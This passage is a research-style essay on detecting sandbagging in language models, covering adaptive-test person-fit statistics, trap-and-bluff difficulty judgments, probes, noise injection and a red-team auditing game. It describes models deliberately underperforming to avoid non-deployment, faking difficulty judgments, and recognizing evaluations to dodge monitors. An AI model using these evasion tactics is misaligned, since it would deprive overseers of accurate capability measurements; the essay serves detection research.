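Suppose its judgments of difficulty have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, and it wants to display an ability of *t*. Its chance of solving an item is then close to

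*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.7/*s*)(*t* − *b*)))

This is the two-parameter model for an honest test-taker with ability *t*, on items with discrimination 1.7/*s*. If *s* is 0.85, the discrimination is 2, which matches the items in the example. The model's answers would then look honest on a fixed test too. If *s* is 1.7, its answers follow difficulty only half as sharply as they should, and a test with a wide range of items could reveal this.

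### Why an adaptive test hides the mismatch

In the person-fit statistic l_z, an answer's weight *w* is zero when the chance of success, *P*, is 50%. Each item adds *P*(1 − *P*)*w*² to the variance used to calculate l_z. This quantity also measures how much the item reveals about whether a model's answers follow difficulty as sharply as they should.

| Chance of success | Share of maximum information about ability | Contribution to the variance behind l_z |
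|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 36% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.21 |

The items that best measure ability are therefore the worst for checking the pattern of answers. If every item had a success rate of exactly 50%, l_z would be zero divided by zero. In practice, the first few items, given before the estimate settles, provide most of the evidence. The usual cut-offs are also unreliable here, because existing person-fit statistics don't follow their usual distribution in adaptive tests (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2006, *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*).

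This limits what the sandbagging results from the safety benchmarks can show. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected selective sandbagging with a fixed set of items, and their ten-item adaptive tests would contain far less of that kind of evidence.

An adaptive test can still catch crude deliberate failure. Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, suggests comparing the success rate with the expected rate, about 50% when the items match the test-taker's ability. If a model fails everything, the test will run out of easier items and the model will score 0%. To use this check, the evaluator has to keep very easy items in the bank. Li, Tang and colleagues removed items with an average accuracy above 95% because they hardly distinguish between models, but a wrong answer to such an item would be especially suspicious.

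Another check looks for runs of unexpected answers. *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000) describes one version, in which the evaluator adds (*X* − *P*)/*N* to two running totals after each answer, where *N* is the length of the test. One total collects surprising failures and returns to zero whenever it would become positive. The other collects surprising successes and returns to zero whenever it would become negative. If either total passes a limit, the answers count as a misfit. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2001) found that such running totals detected misfit better than other statistics did.

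A running total of actual minus expected scores, divided by the test's length, suits a model that starts honestly and begins to fail once it recognizes the test. On a 30-item test, six wrong answers in a row to items with a 50% chance of success would lower the total by 0.1. An honest model would have a 1 in 64 chance of failing any given six such items. A model that pretends to be weaker from the first item alternates between right and wrong answers as an honest one would, so its totals stay small.

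### How people try to cheat adaptive tests

Research on people who deliberately answer items wrong in adaptive tests mostly concerns those who want a higher score. In 1993, Howard Wainer described a strategy in which test-takers first get every item wrong, so that the computer gives them easy ones, and then go back and correct all their answers. Papanastasiou (2001), in *A 'Rearrangement Procedure' for Administering Adaptive Tests When Review Options Are Permitted*, gives this possibility as one reason most adaptive tests didn't let people change earlier answers.

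Answering wrongly on purpose and correcting the answers later is a risky way to take an adaptive test. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered someone who does this on all 30 items of a test. Weaker test-takers could raise their ability estimates by at most 0.2 units. The most able test-takers always lowered theirs, because even a perfect score on easy items can't show high ability. Those who left without correcting their answers could lose 8 units or more.

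That last outcome is the goal of sandbagging, and a ban on changing answers does nothing to prevent it. The result for able test-takers also matters, because if an evaluator suspects sandbagging and gets the model to retry the same items honestly, the items will still be too easy to measure its ability.

*Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) simulated 10,000 people taking a 30-item test. When everyone used Wainer's strategy and could change any answer, the average standard error rose from 0.21 to 2.75. It was only 0.23 when people could change answers only within blocks of five items. *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues, 1999) tested the strategy with both simulated and real test-takers. The strategy raised some estimates and lowered others,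 depending partly on the person's true ability and the estimation method.

An adaptive test usually gives a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Gage Kingsbury described a strategy in 1996 that exploits this pattern. A test-taker who judges the next item to be easier can infer that the last answer was wrong and go back to change it.

People are not very good at telling which test items are harder. Wise (1997) found this in two studies, with 77 and 62 undergraduates, reported in *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty*. In a third study, with 243 students, the strategy produced a small average gain when applied only to guessed answers and an average loss when applied to all answers. According to Papanastasiou, the students couldn't pick the harder of two items better than chance without solving them. They did slightly better after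 solving them, and the most able students did best. This fits the evidence from trap problems that people learn about an item's difficulty mainly by solving it.

Teaching the strategy didn't help either. *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates* (Vispoel, Clough and colleagues, 2002) tested two versions of it on a vocabulary test. People trained to use them gained less from changing their answers than people who reviewed their answers in the ordinary way, largely because the trained people misjudged which items were harder. *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers* (Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler, 2005) tested six versions. In the best one, people changed an answer only when they doubted it and were sure about the difficulty, but even this produced no average gain.

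These failures are weak evidence that a sandbagging model would fail too. Kingsbury's strategy requires people to notice small differences between neighboring items, while a sandbagging model can use rough judgments, and moderate errors may make its answers more believable. A model can also tell from the sequence of items whether the test's estimate of its ability is rising or falling. An evaluator can remove this clue for a model, though not for a person, by giving each item in a fresh session. But the model can still judge each item separately and fail those above its chosen level.

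### Adding items that the test would skip

One remedy is to add a fixed set of items covering the whole range of difficulty to the adaptive test. Suppose the evaluator adds 13 items with a discrimination of 2, at half-unit steps in difficulty from −3 to 3. Suppose also that a model displays an ability of −1, but its difficulty judgments have errors of 1.7 units, so its answers follow difficulty half as sharply as they should. Its l_z on the 13 items would average about −2. Using only items within 0.2 units of the ability estimate, the evaluator would need about 1,200 to reach the same average.

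The 13 fixed items also help to measure ability. For a model that displays an ability of −1, they provide about as much information as four well-matched items, so the test needs a net increase of about nine items. This is a large increase for a ten-item test but a small one for a test that already uses 40. The remedy depends on accurate item parameters, and it would miss a model whose errors happened to be about 0.85 units.

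The evaluator can also start the test at a higher level. Wise and Kingsbury describe school tests that start at the student's level on a previous test. For a new AI model, the evaluator could start at its predecessor's ability level, so that the model has to fail several hard items before it reaches easy ones. A low result would then be unexpected, but a model that really was weaker would also produce one.

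Neither remedy reveals the true ability of a model that fails on purpose, because it can fail the hard items as a weak model would. Difficulty judgments might reveal more, because the evaluator can ask the model how many people would solve an item far above its estimated ability, without asking it to solve the item.

Suppose the evaluator pairs hard items, one trap with one bluff. Suppose also that the difference between a model's two judgments changes by 10 points per unit of ability, with a random spread of 20 points. This effect is a third of the one assumed in the earlier example of such pairs. Four pairs would estimate ability with a standard error of 1. If a model displayed an ability of −1 but judged the items like a model with an ability of 2, the gap would be three standard errors. Measuring it would require eight judgments and no extra attempts.

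No one has calibrated such pairs, and the judgments may not change steadily over three units of ability. Weak models might judge all very hard items alike, and then the pairs would only distinguish between strong models. The calibration therefore has to include honest models at both the displayed and the suspected levels. The evaluator should also choose the pairs before the test begins, so that deliberate failures can't lead to easier pairs.

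## Could a model fake its difficulty judgments too?

Pairs of hard traps and bluffs can reveal hidden ability only if the model reports its judgments of them honestly. A model that fails items on purpose may also misreport how hard they look if it infers that the evaluator treats its judgments as evidence. It could report its actual judgments, overstate the difficulty of every item, or judge each item as a weaker model would.

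The table applies these strategies to the earlier example of a trap and a bluff. It shows the estimate an able model would give of the percentage of people who can solve each item, and what happens if the model gives the same estimate every time.

| What the able model does | Trap | Bluff | Trap minus bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 62 | 75 | −13 |
| Takes 20 points off every estimate | 42 | 55 | −13 |
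| Always says 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Judges as a weak model would | 92 | 45 | 47 |

If the model reports its difficulty judgments honestly, the evaluator can compare its difference of −13 with those of honest models that have the same test score. A model might report honestly because it doesn't see the judgments as part of the test, or because whoever trained it to fail thought only about the answers.

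Rating everything as harder doesn't help the model, because the subtraction cancels the shift. It may even draw attention, because weak models' forecasts of their own success tend to be too high. A model whose lowered forecasts matched its poor results would therefore seem unusually well calibrated. An evaluator would need results from many honest models to judge how unusual that is.

Saying 50% every time doesn't work well either, because it gives a difference of 0, which is closer to the able judges' −13 than to the weak judges' 47.

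A model could also add random errors to its estimates. This would defeat a simpler test that measures only how well a model's ratings match student difficulty, because random numbers would do about as well as a weak model such as Llama2-7B. Trap-and-bluff pairs are more resistant, because random errors average out over repeated estimates. If each estimate has a random error of 30 points, the average of nine estimates from separate sessions has an error of 10 points and is still centered on the honest answer. Averaging would not catch a model that gave the same false estimate every time.

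### Judging as a weaker model would

To look weak on these pairs, a model has to know how weaker models misjudge items, not just which ones they fail. Suppose an able model reasons that weaker models find the bat-and-ball problem hard, so it lowers its estimate of how many people will solve it to 40%. The lower estimate would make it look more able, because people who fall for the trap expect 92% to solve it. The model has to raise its estimates for traps and lower them for bluffs, so it has to recognize both.

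Some evidence suggests that models lack this kind of knowledge. When Li and colleagues asked models to play weak students, the models' accuracy barely changed. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on the activations of 60 models to predict problem difficulty. The best rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.88 for competition mathematics, where difficulty was based on people's results, and 0.58 for school mathematics, where it was based on language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent what people find hard but struggle to predict what other models find hard.

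The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different problems. School problems may differ less in difficulty, which alone would lower the correlation. A correlation of 0.58 is also far from zero, and a model may not need to imitate weak judges precisely. In the example, an able model that moves its estimates only halfway towards the weak judges' would estimate 77% for the trap and 60% for the bluff, and this 17-point difference is exactly the cutoff between the two groups.

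Training can also give a model an ability it lacks. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the right and wrong answers of eight models, and it learned to predict which answers were correct. A developer who wanted to hide a model's ability could presumably train that model on weaker models' difficulty judgments. A model acting on its own would have to rely on what it had read, so evaluators can make imitation harder by keeping the items and the calibration results private.

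### Models that fail on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration of sandbagging in language models in 2024. They used prompts or extra training to make models do badly on particular capability tests while keeping their general performance, according to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their set-ups, in which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. This shows that models can fail selectively when told to, but it doesn't show that they would choose to.

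Later experiments gave models a reason to fail instead of telling them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a model that had the goal of advancing mathematical research, but learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Tice and colleagues add that Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even when the prompt gave it no such goal, apparently because it was trained to be helpful and was trying to stay in use.

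Nobody seems to have asked these models how hard the items were, so it is unclear whether a model that fails on purpose also misreports difficulty.

Asking a model directly whether it sandbags is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to it on three questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six. Asking a model how many students will solve a problem is less leading, and the evaluator can check the answer against the students' results.

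### The auditing game

In a game published in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators can find sandbagging models that someone is trying to hide. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were honest, but the red team had trained odd habits into two of them, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A password restored each sandbagging model's performance, showing that it still had the ability.

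A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. It could read the models' outputs, try different prompts, examine activations and compare the models with a small one it knew to be honest. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

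| Model | What it really did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Yew, the model it suspected most, was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a model of that size to do better and read Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

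Both sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, which defeated the tests based on outputs. The blue team had done better in a practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest ones.

Taylor and colleagues did not try self-evaluation or methods based on uncertainty or calibration, so the game provides no direct evidence about difficulty judgments. The two sandbagging models would probably have responded to them differently. Cedar imitated a weaker model even on tasks that were not in its training, so it might have imitated that model's difficulty judgments too. Oak failed only at hacking challenges that it had to solve with tools, so it might have answered honestly if asked how many people could solve one. Taylor and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers can test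 this.

Real sandbagging might also differ from both. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models may have learned to fail as a reflex, without understanding that they were underperforming. A reflex might not extend to difficulty judgments, but a model that planned its failures could also misreport how difficult it finds a task.

### Can activations replace stated judgments?

If a model might fake its difficulty judgments, an evaluator with access to its activations could use a probe instead of relying on those judgments. The blue team had some success with probes trained to detect deception. The probes gave clearly higher scores for Cedar than for the honest comparison model on many tasks, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The probes also gave false alarms when models used double negatives.

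Difficulty probes have a different weakness: they may detect general difficulty rather than the model's own limits. The gap between the 0.88 and 0.58 that Lugoloobi and Russell found suggests this. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues later found a similar gap between student difficulty and the model's own success on the same problems, which is more direct evidence.

A good difficulty probe also says little about how capable the model is. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiments with competition problems, the correlation rose only from about 0.82 for small models to 0.89 for the largest. They fitted the formula

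1 − ρ = *C* × *N*^(−0.045)

where ρ is the probe's correlation with actual difficulty, *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *C* is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters would close only about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. They recorded activations from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each model had read a question but before it began to answer. They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

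They found this direction using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence and trained another classifier that saw only the text of the question. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged here over the six models:

| Questions | Activations | Stated confidence | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
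| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Activations usually predicted success better than the models' own statements did, though Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence predicted it better on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84). On trivia, the question text alone predicted success slightly better than the activations did. The activations had the advantage on new factual subjects but were little better than chance on school mathematics problems, which take several steps of reasoning.

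Even the better results may partly reflect general difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare a model's activations with those of another model. When Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison, a model's own activations had a clear advantage only for factual questions on which the two models differed.

Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tended to have the lowest scores. If a model gives that reply to a question with a high score, it could therefore be hiding knowledge.

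Another problem with using such a probe on a sandbagging model is that the evaluator trains it on the model's own right and wrong answers. If the model fails chemistry questions on purpose, a probe trained on those answers will learn to predict the deliberate failures. The evaluator would have to train the probe on a subject where the model has no reason to fail on purpose, then apply it to chemistry. The results for cities and birth years make this plausible for factual knowledge, and as few as 160 training questions worked fairly well. The results for school mathematics suggest it would not work for reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test any sandbagging models.

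Waiting until the model has answered doesn't solve this. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used activations from the end of models' answers to predict whether the answers were right, with an AUROC of up to about 0.9. But those activations follow the answer the model chose to give, so a deliberate error may look much like an honest one.

Activations are probably harder to fake than statements, but training can change them. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models against probes worked, though the rules of the auditing game barred the red team from doing this. Small internal changes can also shift a difficulty probe's ratings. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) strengthened four attention heads (components that pass information between words) in a small Qwen model and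 weakened four others. The probe's average rating for problems at difficulty level 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. In a stricter check with separate data, the same kind of change worked for a DeepSeek model but not for Qwen, so the heads' role is uncertain.

### Recovering the hidden performance

An evaluator can also try to break whatever makes the model fail. Tice and colleagues, who presented their method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, did this by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Noise normally makes a model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the deliberate failure before it destroys the ability. The test has four steps:

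1. Measure the unmodified model's score.
2. Add noise at 100 increasing strengths and measure the score at each.
3. Repeat this with five different sets of random noise.
4. Divide the best score by the original one.

If a model scores 40% and reaches 60% with noise, its improvement ratio is 1.5. Across a range of models and tests, average ratios were 1.00 to 1.14 for models that weren't sandbagging and 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models outside its training data.

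Some of the largest ratios don't prove that the noise recovered any ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 on school science questions means its original score was below 10%. Random answers to four-option questions would score 25%, so noise that only made the model answer at random could raise that score at least 2.5-fold.

The results on school mathematics problems are more convincing because a model can't get those right by picking a letter at random. Llama-8B's ratio on them was 1.80 when it sandbagged and 1.14 when it did its best. The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a much bigger model. It was told to do its best but came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its ratio was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note said the opposite, though each figure comes from a single measurement.

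The method worked less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game, and the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where models sandbagged and 1.04 where they did not. Models prompted to sandbag typically have a ratio of about 2, so noise seems to disrupt prompted sandbagging more easily than trained imitation.

Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. For each test, the blue team took one example of Claude Opus 4 solving a task and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, keeping the version that improved most. This raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked. After the game, the same method raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain therefore showed that Oak could do better, but it didn't measure how much ability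 Oak had been hiding.

An improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

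If the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do, the cause of a low score matters less. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that models with a learned password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag for their own reasons. A model might also perform well only while it thinks it is being trained. Demonstrating one task may not help with another, since training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

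Difficulty judgments have the same limit as this training, because an honest model held back by a poor prompt could also judge items better than its score suggests. But they take few resources to collect. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or train Oak on the hacking challenges. Judgments could help a team in that position decide which models to train first, and on which tasks.

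### What laboratories check now

Laboratories mostly look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI monitored everything GPT-6 Astra did during internal use with tools, including its reasoning. OpenAI also measures how often models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and whether they act on that reasoning in ways that undermine the result.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that its evidence of undetected sandbagging comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and says the findings show that methods beyond reading the model's reasoning are needed. According to the news site Forkast, monitors that see only a model's actions work better on Astra than on GPT-5.6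 Sol. Such monitors may not help much with sandbagging, because the only action they would see is a wrong answer.

Research on sandbagging often relies on written reasoning as well. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if an AI judge concludes from the model's reasoning that the error was deliberate. This rule excludes accidental mistakes, but it would also miss deliberate errors that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal.

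Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic reports that the model complies more often than other recent Claude models when prompted to assert things it knows are false, so someone who controlled its prompt might be able to make it misreport difficulty.

Models also increasingly recognize evaluations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which this awareness made models take fewer covert actions, so a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognizes the test.

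Difficulty judgments may have an advantage here because a request for one can look like ordinary work, such as a teacher asking a chatbot which quiz questions a class will find hard. An evaluator could ask about the same trap and bluff twice, once in an obvious test and once in a teacher's request. An honest model should give about the same difference between the two items both times. A model that gave a difference of 47 points in the test and −13 in the teacher's request would have judged like a weak model only when it was being evaluated. Nobody seems to have tried this with a sandbagging model, and the comparison would fail if the model imitated a weak judge in both settings.
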